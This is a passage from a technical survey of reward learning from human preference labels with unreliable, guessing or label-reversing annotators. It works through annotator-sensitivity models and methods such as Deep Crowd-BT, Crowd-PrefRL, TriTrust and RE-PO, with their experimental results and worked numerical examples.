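Low attention greatly increases the number of labels needed, even when the level of attention is known. A label carries $\beta^2P(1-P)$ of information about the gap, so halving the sensitivity $\beta$ roughly quarters that information on close calls. By Xing's lower bound, determining whether a gap is 1 or −1 with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels at a sensitivity of 1 and at least 325 at 0.1.

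#### Signs of varying attention in real votes

If one score per item and one common sensitivity explained all choices, the log-odds of choosing A over B plus the log-odds of choosing B over C would equal the log-odds of choosing A over C. Xing tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce made up 4.2% of their weighted sum of squares. In simulations where voters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, sampling noise produced 2.5% on average and exceeded 3.5% in one run out of 20.

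The deviation is probably real but small. The best set of scores loses about 0.003 bits per vote because of it. It also weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. Uneven attention is one of several possible explanations. The votes combine many prompts and people, and voters who want different things could produce the same pattern.

Response times might help distinguish a close call from an overlooked difference. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gaps. Participants' sensitivities ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap, but response times carried some. They fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. However, anyone who looked could see every difference in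 that experiment. Someone who can't find an important error in a long answer may take as long as someone judging a real tie, or may answer quickly because both options seem fine.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) train reward models on such signals in *ResponseRank*. They rank comparisons by how strong each preference seems, for instance treating faster answers as stronger preferences. Because some people answer more slowly than others, they rank only within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers. In simulations, their method matched Bradley–Terry with 61–83% of the data. They also note that, under reasonable assumptions, rankings of preference strength determine rewards up to a linear transformation. This is a stronger guarantee than the pair-specific model can offer, but it requires response times to depend on the size of the reward gap rather than on how easy the gap is to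 see.

### When uncertainty belongs to the answer

Some answers divide opinion more than others. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that predict both an average reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer. With normally distributed rewards,

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right).$$

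Adding a constant to every $r$, or multiplying every $r$ and every $s$ by the same positive number, does not change the probability of any comparison. The comparisons determine the sign of $r$ only because the model has no annotators who systematically prefer the worse answer.

Typical preference data leave more ambiguities than those Fang and colleagues prove. With two answers per prompt, the comparison determines only the fraction inside $\Phi$. A gap of 1 over a combined spread of 1 gives A an 84% chance of winning, and so does a gap of 3 over a combined spread of 3. If every answer has its own free $r$ and $s$, each prompt can be rescaled separately. Even comparing all three pairs among three answers gives only three numbers for four unknowns. Only assumptions about how the network generalises can relate the values for one prompt to those for another.

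Their remedy is to add two anchors, which are fixed thresholds such as "acceptable" and "good". Suppose that the thresholds are $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, and that an answer exceeds them with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$. Converting the probabilities into normal quantiles, $z_1 = \Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2 = \Phi^{-1}(q_2)$, gives two equations with one solution:

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

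With thresholds at 0 and 1, an answer that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $r = 1$ and $s = 1$. An answer that passes them 69% and 50% of the time also has $r = 1$, but $s = 2$. The two answers are equally good on average, but people differ more about the second.

The formulas contain no comparisons, so all of the identification comes from the outside labels. Fang and colleagues obtained these labels from another reward model or from language-model judges, so the scale and meaning of the new rewards depend on those models. When they trained a small model on the MultiPref dataset, its accuracy on the RewardBench test set was 71.7% with Bradley–Terry, 73.2% with means and variances but no anchors, and 78.4–82.1% with anchors. On another test, PPE-P, one anchored version reached 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.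 Part of the gain on RewardBench may come from training on labels from stronger models, in addition to fixing the scale.

### Assumptions that break the ambiguities

#### A shared reward function

Overlapping pairs fix the ratios between annotators' sensitivities, but most language-model datasets have few of them. If a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with different answers and each judged by only one of 50 annotators, there are 1,000 reward gaps and 50 sensitivities to estimate, minus one for the scale, from only 1,000 choice probabilities. This leaves the 49 ratios between the annotators' sensitivities undetermined. Without further assumptions, a developer can't even tell which annotators' sensitivities have the same sign.

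A reward function that computes scores from an answer's features can make annotators comparable even when they judge different pairs. Let the reward be $\theta_1$ times an answer's accuracy plus $\theta_2$ times its clarity. Suppose two annotators judge different pairs, each differing only by one unit of accuracy, and prefer the more accurate answer with log-odds of 2 and 1. Then $\beta_1\theta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2\theta_1 = 1$, so annotator 1 is twice as sensitive. But if annotator 2 only sees pairs that differ in clarity, the second equation becomes $\beta_2\theta_2 = 1$, and the comparisons no longer determine the ratio of $\beta_1$ to $\beta_2$. The same could happen if one annotator judged only medical answers and another only legal ones.

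A neural network offers a weaker guarantee than this, since a large enough network can assign any reward to any answer. It will usually generalise sensibly from one annotator's pairs to another's, but that depends on how training works rather than on what the data determine. Hosseini and colleagues make this distinction about their own experiments on control tasks, which their theorem doesn't cover because the annotators had no pairs in common.

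#### A reliable majority

Neither overlap nor a shared reward function determines the sign of the reward. Most methods take the sign from their first Bradley–Terry fit, which follows the pooled votes, so they rely on aligned annotators outnumbering those with opposite preferences.

The first fit can rank the worse answer higher even when most annotators tend to choose the better one. Suppose three annotators have a sensitivity of 0.2 and a fourth has a sensitivity of −1. With a gap of 2, the three choose the better answer 60% of the time and the fourth chooses it 12% of the time. If all four provide equally many labels, the better answer gets only 48% of the votes, so the first fit ranks it lower. The starting point needs a majority of votes for the better answer, and annotators with more labels or a sensitivity further from zero have more influence on the vote.

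#### Priors

A prior can help determine the sign only if it treats positive and negative sensitivities differently. BoRaEM's zero-centred prior assigns the same probability to a solution and its reverse, so it can't determine which is correct.

Suppose instead that each annotator, independently of the others, has a 90% chance of being aligned, and that the comparisons divide the annotators into two opposing camps. If the camps have three members and one member, the probabilities of the two possible directions are in the ratio

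$$\frac{0.9^3\times 0.1}{0.1^3\times 0.9} = 81.$$

In general, the ratio is 9 raised to the difference in size between the camps, so if the camps are equal in size, both directions are equally likely. Further labels from the same people can make it clearer who belongs to which camp, but they can't change the ratio once that is clear. When the difference is large, the ratio becomes enormous, which is reasonable only if people are reversed for separate reasons, but a confusing instruction could reverse dozens of people at once.

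#### Anchors and prior knowledge

Known rewards can serve as an anchor, so no annotator's skill has to be measured. One reward gap known in advance fixes the scale and the sign, and two known rewards also fix the shift. Knowing which of two answers is better is enough to fix the sign. A developer could write a few dozen pairs with obvious winners, such as a correct answer and a page of gibberish, and score them with the finished reward model, without asking annotators to judge them. If the worse answers tend to score higher, the developer flips the sign of every reward and sensitivity. A single pair could mislead, because a reward model may score an unusual text wrongly even when its overall sign is right. If the annotators fall into groups that are connected neither by shared items nor by the reward function, each group needs its own anchor.

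A pretrained model may provide such knowledge without anybody adding it. In one of the PIQA experiments in *REALM*, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time. Each question had two options, so these two reversed almost every answer, and there was no reliable majority. With ordinary fine-tuning, the largest model followed the reversed labels and ended at 26% accuracy on the test questions. With *REALM*, the same model reached 76%, close to the 78% it achieved with correct labels. The likelihood can't have favoured the correct solution, because a reversed one would have explained more of the labels. The most plausible reason is that the model already contained some information about the answers before fine-tuning, and therefore started closer to the correct solution than to the reversed one.

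## Reward models for control tasks: Deep Crowd-BT, Crowd-PrefRL and TriTrust

A reward model for a simulated robot usually starts from random weights, with no pretrained knowledge of tasks like walking or opening doors to help it find the right direction. Everything it learns about the task therefore comes from the annotators.

### From clips to a policy

In a control task, annotators compare trajectories, which are recordings of the states $s_t$ that a system passed through and the actions $a_t$ that it took. The network scores single steps, and the reward of a clip $\tau$ is the sum

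$$r(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t).$$

The reward difference between two clips then goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as before. Each label compares whole clips, so how much each step contributed must be inferred during training. If clips that contain a fall repeatedly lose their comparisons, the network learns to give low rewards to the steps those clips share.

Summing rewards over a 50-step clip turns a difference of 0.04 per step into a gap of 2, so even an untrained network can produce noticeable gaps between clips.

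It also makes the additive constant matter more. Adding 1 to the reward of every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. But in a game that can end early, it increases the incentive to stay alive, and subtracting 1 increases the incentive to die quickly.

Next, a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the learned reward. The policy may reach states that no annotator saw, where the learned reward is little more than a guess. Many methods therefore record new clips from the improved policy, ask for more comparisons and refit the reward. This means early labelling errors can affect which clips the annotators see later. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, cites the B-Pref benchmark, in which 10% wrong labels lowered performance by up to 20%.

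### Deep Crowd-BT

In *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, Zhang and Kashima (2021) combined Crowd-BT with a neural reward network. They worked with recorded play from Atari games and collected no new clips during training. They scored each clip by the average reward of its steps rather than the sum.

Crowd-BT gives each annotator one fixed reliability. Zhang and Kashima thought this wasted information, because other people's answers to the same question and the question's difficulty also help indicate whether a label is right. In Deep Crowd-BT, a second network predicts a separate reliability $\eta_i$ for every label $i$, and this replaces the annotator's $\eta_k$ in Crowd-BT's formula.

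This reliability network has three inputs:

- a learned vector that represents the annotator;
- the vectors of the other annotators who judged the same pair, averaged separately for those who chose A, chose B or called it a tie;
- the current reward model's probability that A is better.

Training starts with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, while the reliability network learns to output 0.99 for every label. The algorithm then alternates between several gradient steps on the reward network and several on the reliability network. A penalty modelled on Crowd-BT's virtual item keeps the clip scores near zero.

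The extra inputs let the reliability network compensate for errors in the reward model. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives A an 88% chance of being better, while the other annotators all chose B. The reliability network can learn to output 0.1 in such cases. The predicted chance that the next annotator also chooses B is then $0.9\times0.88 + 0.1\times0.12$, or 80%, so the model fits the labels well despite the wrong reward. A reliability below 0.5 also makes the formula treat a vote for B as evidence for A, which pushes the reward further in the wrong direction. Plain Crowd-BT has a single reliability per annotator, so it can make this mistake only for all of an annotator's labels at once. Starting the reliability at 0.99 makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

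#### The Atari test

Zhang and Kashima sampled 50,000 clips of 30 steps from each of four games and simulated 2,500 annotators, who labelled at most 20 pairs each. They drew each annotator's accuracy from a Beta(7,3) distribution, which has a mean of 0.7. When annotators made a mistake, they picked one of the two wrong answers at random, and one of those was usually a tie. An annotator therefore chose the worse clip more often than the better one only if their accuracy was below one third. That should apply to about 20 of the 2,500, so the test had many careless annotators but almost no reversed ones.

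The same reinforcement learning algorithm then trained a policy on each learned reward. Deep Crowd-BT led to the best final scores on Seaquest and Enduro. On Breakout and BeamRider, taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward led to similar final scores but slower learning. Plain Bradley–Terry also reached a similar final score on BeamRider. Zhang and Kashima reported these results as learning curves averaged over three repeats, so small differences between the methods mean little.

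Zhang and Kashima also removed the new inputs on two of the games. On Breakout, removing the other annotators' answers lowered performance, but removing the current reward as well, which leaves plain Crowd-BT, raised it slightly above the full model. On Seaquest, removing the other annotators' answers made little difference, while removing the reward input clearly lowered performance. They suggest that the simpler model may have overfitted less on Breakout, but had no explanation for the difference between the games. Results from two games can't establish that the extra inputs are worth having.

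### Crowd-PrefRL

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimates the annotators' accuracy before fitting any reward. Every annotator labels every pair, the method combines their answers into one label per pair, and an ordinary reward model learns from the combined labels. Errors in the reward model therefore can't distort the accuracy estimates, but the reward model can't improve them either.

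#### Accuracy from covariance

The estimates come from a spectral method introduced in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013). Write each answer as +1 if the annotator picked the first clip and −1 if they picked the second. If annotators $k$ and $l$ make errors independently, given the right answer, the covariance of their answers is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(k,l) = (1-b^2)(2\eta_k-1)(2\eta_l-1).$$

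This version of the formula follows *Active Semi-supervised Transfer Learning (ASTL) for Offline BCI Calibration* (2018), which applies the method to brain–computer interfaces. Here $b$ is the share of pairs where the first clip is better minus the share where the second is. If the clips are in random order, $b$ is zero and the covariance is $c_k c_l$, where $c_k = 2\eta_k-1$. The same products give three annotators' reliabilities from their agreement rates, and here they are used for a crowd of any size.

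A table in which every entry is such a product has rank one, and its leading eigenvector is proportional to the list of $c_k$. For a covariance matrix, the leading eigenvector $v$ is the set of weights of fixed total size that makes the weighted vote vary most from question to question. Annotators who track the right answer get large weights because their answers vary together, while a guesser gets a small weight because their answers vary independently of everyone else's. The combined label for each pair is the sign of the weighted vote $\sum_k v_k y_k$, where $y_k$ is annotator $k$'s answer.

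The table's diagonal doesn't fit this pattern. An annotator's covariance with themselves is 1 however skilled they are (when $b = 0$ and they have no position bias), and the simplest version of the method leaves these 1s in place. Take one annotator with reliability 0.9 and two with 0.6. The exact weights would be in the ratio 1 to 0.25 to 0.25, so the best annotator would outvote the other two together. With 1s on the diagonal, the ratio is 1 to 0.77 to 0.77, and the method returns the majority vote. With 14 annotators at 0.6 instead of two, the ratio is 1 to 0.41, which is closer to the exact value, so the method works better with a larger crowd.

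Reversing the sign of every weight gives an equally good eigenvector so, as usual, the covariances can't distinguish a ranking from its reverse. Chhan and colleagues resolve this by assuming that most annotators judge by the same intended reward. Negative weights then indicate people who consistently disagree with the majority. The paper also uses these weights to look for minority views.

#### Simulated crowds

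Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds of 7 annotators, 100 of 11 and 100 of 15 for a task in which a two-legged figure walks. The annotators followed the sensitivity model with some accidental errors added, and most were wrong on 15% to 40% of pairs. The spectral labels were more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by 0 to 4 percentage points, and the advantage was larger when the annotators differed more. They were also more accurate than the best annotator in nearly every crowd. These annotators violate the method's main assumption, since people who follow the sensitivity model tend to be wrong on the same close calls, so the method evidently tolerates some shared errors.

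Chhan and colleagues chose two crowds of 15 for the policy tests. In the first, the spectral labels were about 4 points more accurate than the majority vote, a gap near the top of the usual range. Policies trained on the spectral labels did better on all three tasks, and on two of them came close to policies trained on perfect labels. In the second crowd, where the two kinds of label were about equally accurate, there was little difference between the policies. Each average covers six of ten runs, because they dropped the best two and the worst two.

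Crowd-PrefRL needs many labels, since a crowd of 15 must answer every question 15 times. With the same number of labels, a developer could label 15 times as many pairs once each, an approach that gave much better rankings in Chen and colleagues' simulations of Crowd-BT. Crowd-PrefRL also discards the margin of the weighted vote, so a narrow majority has the same effect on the reward model's training as a unanimous one.

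### TriTrust

Hosseini and colleagues propose TriTrust alongside their identifiability theorem. Like the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model, it gives each annotator one signed sensitivity $\beta_k$ in $\sigma(\beta_k\Delta)$, but it computes rewards with a neural network. The name refers to trusting an annotator's preferences when $\beta_k$ is positive, ignoring them when it is near zero and reversing them when it is negative. TriTrust needs only one label per pair, and annotators need not share any pairs.

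#### How a sensitivity moves

Let $\Delta_i$ be the reward of the chosen clip minus that of the rejected one. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to annotator $k$'s sensitivity is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \beta_k} = \sum_i \Delta_i\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta_k\Delta_i)\big),$$

where the sum runs over that annotator's labels. Gradient training raises the sensitivity when this is positive and lowers it when it is negative.

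If an annotator has a current sensitivity of 0.5 and judges pairs with a gap of 2, each label that agrees with the current reward adds 0.54 to the slope, and each one that contradicts it subtracts 1.46. The model's predicted agreement rate is 73%, and at that rate the two effects cancel. If the annotator agrees on 88% of pairs, the average slope is +0.30 and the sensitivity rises until it reaches 1. If they guess, the average slope is −0.46 and the sensitivity falls towards zero. Hosseini and colleagues prove that a guesser's expected update always moves the sensitivity towards zero and vanishes once it gets there. If the annotator agrees on only 12% of pairs, the average slope is −1.22, and the sensitivity passes through zero and settles at −1.

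All of this measures annotators against the current reward. If that reward is backwards, the same equations turn good annotators negative.

#### Bounding and normalising

Hosseini and colleagues found that the raw sensitivities could grow without limit. When $\beta_k\Delta$ becomes very large, the logistic function is nearly flat, and the reward network stops learning. They therefore train an unrestricted number $u_k$ for each annotator, squeeze it between −1 and 1, and divide by the largest result:

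$$t_k = \tanh(u_k), \qquad \beta_k = \frac{t_k}{\max_j |t_j|}.$$

The division also raises every annotator's starting sensitivity from 0.01, the initial value of each $u_k$, to exactly 1. At 0.01, the labels would barely move the reward. During training, the algorithm treats the maximum as a constant, so a change in one annotator's $u_k$ doesn't produce gradients for the others.

#### The confidence weight and the two losses

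Labels from guessers can still mislead the reward network while their sensitivities are on the way down. TriTrust therefore multiplies each annotator's part of the reward loss by a confidence weight,

$$w_k = \frac{K\,|t_k|}{\sum_j |t_j|},$$

where $K$ is the number of annotators. The weights average 1 and ignore the sign, so a consistent adversary keeps full weight.

Suppose three annotators have $t_k = 0.8$ and a fourth has 0.08. Their sensitivities are 1 and 0.1, and their weights are 1.29 and 0.13. When the gap is near zero, a label from one of the first three would move the reward 10 times as far as a label from the fourth under the likelihood alone, and 100 times as far with the weights. If the fourth annotator's sensitivity really is 0.1, TriTrust makes less use of their labels than maximum likelihood would, but it is better protected against noise.

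Training then uses two losses. Square brackets mark quantities that the algorithm treats as constants when it computes the gradient, a device called stop-gradient:

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\sum_i w_{k_i}\log\sigma\big([\beta_{k_i}]\,\Delta_i\big), \qquad L_{\text{skill}} = -\sum_i \log\sigma\big(\beta_{k_i}[\Delta_i]\big).$$

The first loss updates only the reward network, with the weights also held constant, and the second updates only the sensitivities. Without the weights, one joint loss would produce the same updates. With them, a joint loss would also multiply each sensitivity's update by $w_k$, so an annotator whose sensitivity came close to zero early in training would be almost stuck there, even if their later labels were good. With separate losses, the sensitivity can still recover. However, because of the split, TriTrust doesn't maximise any single likelihood, so the usual argument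 that each round improves the fit doesn't apply.

#### Why the reward starts at zero

TriTrust starts with a reward of zero for every clip and, after the division, a sensitivity of 1 for every annotator. Its first update is therefore an ordinary Bradley–Terry step, as in Jin and colleagues' algorithm, which starts the same way.

The size of the gaps matters in the next few updates. At a gap of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 1, the model predicts agreement on 52.5% of pairs. Sensitivity rises for annotators who agree more often than this and falls for the others.

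Suppose the network starts with random rewards and typical gaps of 1.4. The model predicts agreement on 80% of pairs, but random rewards usually agree with any annotator, skilled or not, on about half, so all the sensitivities fall. They start from $u_k = 0.01$, and dividing by the largest $t_k$ makes the slopes about 100 times steeper, so a single update can make every sensitivity negative. The model then treats every label as reversed and learns the opposite of the pooled vote. If this account is right, starting with large random rewards should lead to wrong rewards when most annotators are reliable and correct ones when most are adversaries.

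### Where the majority tips

Hosseini and colleagues tested whether TriTrust learns the correct direction of the reward, using artificial 50-step trajectories with a known reward. They counted a run as correct if the learned and true rewards had a correlation above 0.5. TriTrust was correct in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one adversary, but in none with one reliable annotator and three adversaries. When they replaced the zero initialization with a large random one, TriTrust was correct in only 36% of runs with the first mixture.

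A separate set of tests, also with 200 runs per mixture, varied the size of the starting gaps. The columns give the root-mean-square starting gap, and the entries give the percentage of correct runs.

| Annotators | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 adversary | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 34.5 | 16 |
| 2 reliable, 1 adversary, 1 guesser | 100 | 100 | 98 | 92 | 34.5 | 28.5 |
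| 3 reliable, 1 guesser | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 13 | 0 |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversaries | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 60.5 | 81.5 |

In the third row nobody is an adversary, yet every run fails with the largest starting values. In the last row the same values make most runs succeed. The large starting values work against whichever side has the majority, as they would if the first updates had turned every annotator negative. If they only decided the direction at random, both rows would move towards 50%.

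A standard untrained network that sums over 50 steps has starting gaps of about 0.25 to 0.5. With gaps of that size, the first mixture still came out right in at least 98.5% of runs. Starting at zero is therefore an easy precaution for ordinary networks, although it matters more in the second row, where the reliable annotators have a smaller lead. Changing the trajectory length between 10 and 200 steps made no difference to the zero-start version, provided the learning rate shrank as the trajectories grew.

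#### Ten annotators

A larger sweep tested every mixture of reliable, guessing and adversarial annotators in a pool of ten, with 100 runs for each mixture. Success depended on whether reliable annotators outnumbered adversaries. When they did, the zero-start version found the intended reward in about 99% of runs across the synthetic tests. Guessers don't affect this condition, so reliable annotators can be a small minority of the pool.

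Guessers do shrink the better clip's lead. With three reliable annotators and one adversary, that clip gets 69% of the votes at a gap of 2. With two reliable annotators, one adversary and seven guessers, it gets 54%, a majority that can easily fail to show up in a small dataset.

When adversaries outnumber reliable annotators, TriTrust still separates the two groups but classifies the adversaries as reliable and the reliable annotators as adversarial. Its sensitivities can then look as convincing as those from a successful run.

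*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) addresses a related problem where this threshold need not apply. The agent already receives a reward from its environment, and trainers of unknown reliability tell it whether single actions were right or wrong. The method uses what the agent has learned from the environment as a prior for which actions are good, so the direction doesn't depend on the trainers alone. In preliminary tests with simulated trainers, asking about the most uncertain actions sped up learning in most tasks. However, a developer who needs comparisons because there is no reward to start from can't use this method.

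#### Adversaries who are only partly adversarial

Real annotators who misunderstand a task are rarely wrong every time. Hosseini and colleagues therefore kept three reliable annotators and made the fourth less consistently wrong, again over 200 runs per case. When the fourth annotator's true sensitivity was −0.5 or −0.25, the estimate settled directly at a negative value, which was closer to zero for the weaker annotator. When the annotator reversed a random half of their answers, which amounts to guessing, the estimate settled at zero. When they reversed a quarter, they were still right more often than wrong, and the estimate ended mildly positive after a short dip below zero early in training.

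All of these sensitivities reached their final level within the first few dozen of 400 training steps. TriTrust thus grades annotators rather than just sorting them into three types. The brief dip means a developer shouldn't exclude an annotator because of a negative early estimate.

### Policies trained with an adversary in the pool

For the policy tests, Hosseini and colleagues added TriTrust to PEBBLE, a standard method that treats all labels alike as it alternates between fitting a reward and training a policy. They simulated three reliable annotators and a fourth who was either an adversary or a guesser. No two annotators judged the same pair.

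They compared TriTrust with plain PEBBLE and two methods for noisy labels. *RIME*, by Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, selects which individual comparisons to trust based on how well each label matches the current predictions. The other, MCP, blends comparisons together so that each bad label has less effect.

With an adversary in the pool, TriTrust reached a success rate of about 85% on a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a target area, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. RIME levelled off at about half of TriTrust's rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. On a running task, TriTrust scored about 800, while RIME, the best of the other methods, scored 570. From the middle of training onwards, TriTrust matched the policy trained on the true reward on this task. On a door-opening task, TriTrust also kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's fell sharply. When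 a guesser replaced the adversary, every method learned the sweeping task and the gaps between methods narrowed.

Part of that narrowing comes from the data rather than the methods. For an algorithm that ignores who gave each label, one adversary among four annotators is equivalent to two guessers among four, because one reversed vote cancels one good vote. Replacing the adversary with a guesser therefore also gives PEBBLE, RIME and MCP cleaner labels.

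The comparison is also uneven because RIME and MCP were designed for scattered errors and don't use annotators' identities, so they can't detect that one person supplies almost all the wrong labels. TriTrust's lead over them shows how valuable identities are when an annotator's labels are consistently reversed. It is much weaker evidence about whether TriTrust uses those identities better than Crowd-BT or another annotator model would.

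#### Against a reliability model

Hosseini and colleagues compared TriTrust in one experiment with a version that kept the same reward network but replaced the sensitivities with a Dawid–Skene-style reliability for each annotator. The experiment used a walking task with two reliable annotators, two guessers and one adversary. After 200,000 steps, TriTrust scored more than 800 and the reliability version was near 400. TriTrust later held about 950, while the reliability version levelled off at about 850 and dropped to roughly 700 near the end.

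The annotators in this test were perfectly aligned, random or perfectly reversed. For these three types, reliabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 in Crowd-BT's formula give the same choice probabilities as sensitivities of 1, 0 and −1. Both models therefore describe these annotators equally well, so the difference in results must come from how the algorithms fit the models. This may be because the reliability formula gives very little influence to labels that contradict a large gap in estimated reward, which makes early mistakes in the reward harder to correct.

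The same experiment supports the confidence weight. With bounded and normalised sensitivities but no weights, the score stayed at about 550. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to the reward network learning noise from the two guessers. All of these results come from one mixture of annotators on one task.

#### Is an adversary more useful than a guesser?

Hosseini and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons on the walking task from 500 to 5,000, with five annotators and five runs per combination. Pools with mostly reliable annotators did fairly well with 500 comparisons and had largely levelled off by 2,000 to 3,000. Pools with more guessers needed more comparisons but could catch up. In pools dominated by adversaries, extra comparisons didn't bring the improvement seen in the other pools.

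TriTrust can learn from an adversary's labels by reversing them, but not from a guesser's. With two reliable annotators and three guessers, the score after 500 comparisons was 263. Replacing one guesser with an adversary raised it to 533. Across the four matched pairs of pools, the average gain was 98 at 500 comparisons and 36 at 1,000, and it had disappeared by 3,000. But one of the four pairs did not show a gain at 500, and each pool was run only five times. The result also depends on the adversary reversing every kind of judgment, which is easy to simulate but probably rare in practice.

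#### Real annotators

Deep Crowd-BT, Crowd-PrefRL and TriTrust have been tested only with simulated annotators, whose skill stayed fixed. Real crowds seem to be less consistent. *PrefMoE* (2026), which combines several reward models, starts from the observation that people comparing the same robot clips contradict one another, apply different criteria, and judge inconsistently over time.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mainly used simulated labels that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. In another test, with crowdsourced human labels, none of the methods predicted the choices well, and choosing questions actively was no better than choosing them at random. None of those methods modelled individual annotators, so TriTrust might have done better. But the paper suggests that the annotators may have wanted different behaviours,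 and a single sensitivity per person would not describe such differences correctly.

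## Language-model training with estimated reliability: RE-PO and its alternatives

Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization (*RE-PO*) uses Crowd-BT's annotator reliabilities in a language-model training procedure that has no separate reward model. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers by 227 people, fitting a separate reliability to each person.

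### How DPO replaces the reward model

The procedure is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Normally a developer fits a reward model and then trains the language model to produce high-reward answers, with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of itself, the reference model. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, show how DPO merges the two steps. Under the penalty, the best language model $\pi$ gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\gamma}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. (DPO papers usually write $\beta$ for $\gamma$.) Solving for the reward gives $\gamma\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels in a comparison, which leaves

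$$\Delta = \gamma\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right].$$

Every language model therefore implies a reward, and DPO trains the model directly on the Bradley–Terry loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as likely as before, while the rejected answer's probability stays the same, the gap $\Delta$ is 1. Small changes to each word's probability are enough to produce such a large factor, because an answer's probability is a product over hundreds of words.

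DPO training starts with the model equal to its reference, so every gap automatically starts at exactly zero. In TriTrust, this starting point had to be set deliberately.

### One label through an iteration

RE-PO assumes that each comparison has a latent correct preference, drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula with the implied reward, and that annotator $k$ reports it correctly with probability $\eta_k$. This is Crowd-BT's likelihood with the language model's implied reward in place of the free scores. The E-step therefore uses Crowd-BT's formula for the posterior probability $w_i$ that label $i$ is correct.

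The language model then trains on a soft label, which treats the comparison as $w_i$ of a vote for the chosen answer and $1-w_i$ of a vote for the rejected one:

$$L = -\sum_i\big[w_i\log\sigma(\Delta_i) + (1-w_i)\log\sigma(-\Delta_i)\big].$$

In exact EM, each annotator's new reliability would be the average weight of all their labels. Recomputing that after every training step would be slow, so RE-PO uses only the labels in the current batch and moves part of the way towards their average:

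$$\eta_k \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\eta_k + \alpha\,\bar w_k.$$

Here $\bar w_k$ is the average weight of annotator $k$'s labels in the batch, and $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. The update is an exponential moving average. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an old estimate loses half its influence in about seven updates, and with $\alpha = 0.001$ in about 700.

Suppose an annotator with a current reliability of 0.8 chose an answer that the model ranks 1.5 below the alternative. The model gives the chosen answer a probability of $\sigma(-1.5) = 0.18$ of being better, so

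$$w = \frac{0.8\times0.18}{0.8\times0.18+0.2\times0.82} = 0.47.$$

Under ordinary DPO, the loss gradient with respect to the gap would have size $1-0.18 = 0.82$ for this label. In RE-PO it is $0.47-0.18 = 0.29$, about a third as large. The soft-label loss for this comparison is lowest at a gap of −0.11, so the label now moves the model towards rating the two answers about equally rather than firmly preferring the chosen one.

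Suppose the batch has two more labels from the same annotator, which agree with the model at gaps of 1.5 and 0.5. Their weights are 0.95 and 0.87, and the average weight of all three labels is 0.76. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the annotator's reliability falls from 0.800 to 0.796. If other annotators' labels later widen the model's gap on the disputed pair to −4, the disputed label's weight falls to 0.07 and its pull to 0.05.

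Cao and colleagues write that a low weight flips the direction of training towards the true preference, but this can't happen while the annotator's reliability is above 0.5. The weight is then always higher than $\sigma(\Delta)$, so the label still pulls the model towards the chosen answer, however weakly. RE-PO can reduce the effect of such an annotator's wrong label to almost nothing, but only other labels can correct the model's preference on that pair.

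### What the recovery theorem assumes

Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability updates converge to each annotator's true reliability. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated preference model, meaning that $\sigma(\Delta)$ already equals the true probability that the chosen answer is better. It also requires some of these probabilities to differ from 0.5.

The proof then has two steps. If $\eta_k$ is correct, the average posterior weight equals the share of labels that are correct, so the update leaves $\eta_k$ unchanged. With the rewards held fixed, the log-likelihood is strictly concave in $\eta_k$, so it has a single maximum and the updates can't converge to any other value. For example, suppose an annotator with reliability 0.8 judges pairs with a true gap of 2. Starting from an estimate of 0.9, the updates give 0.87, then 0.84, and eventually converge to 0.80.

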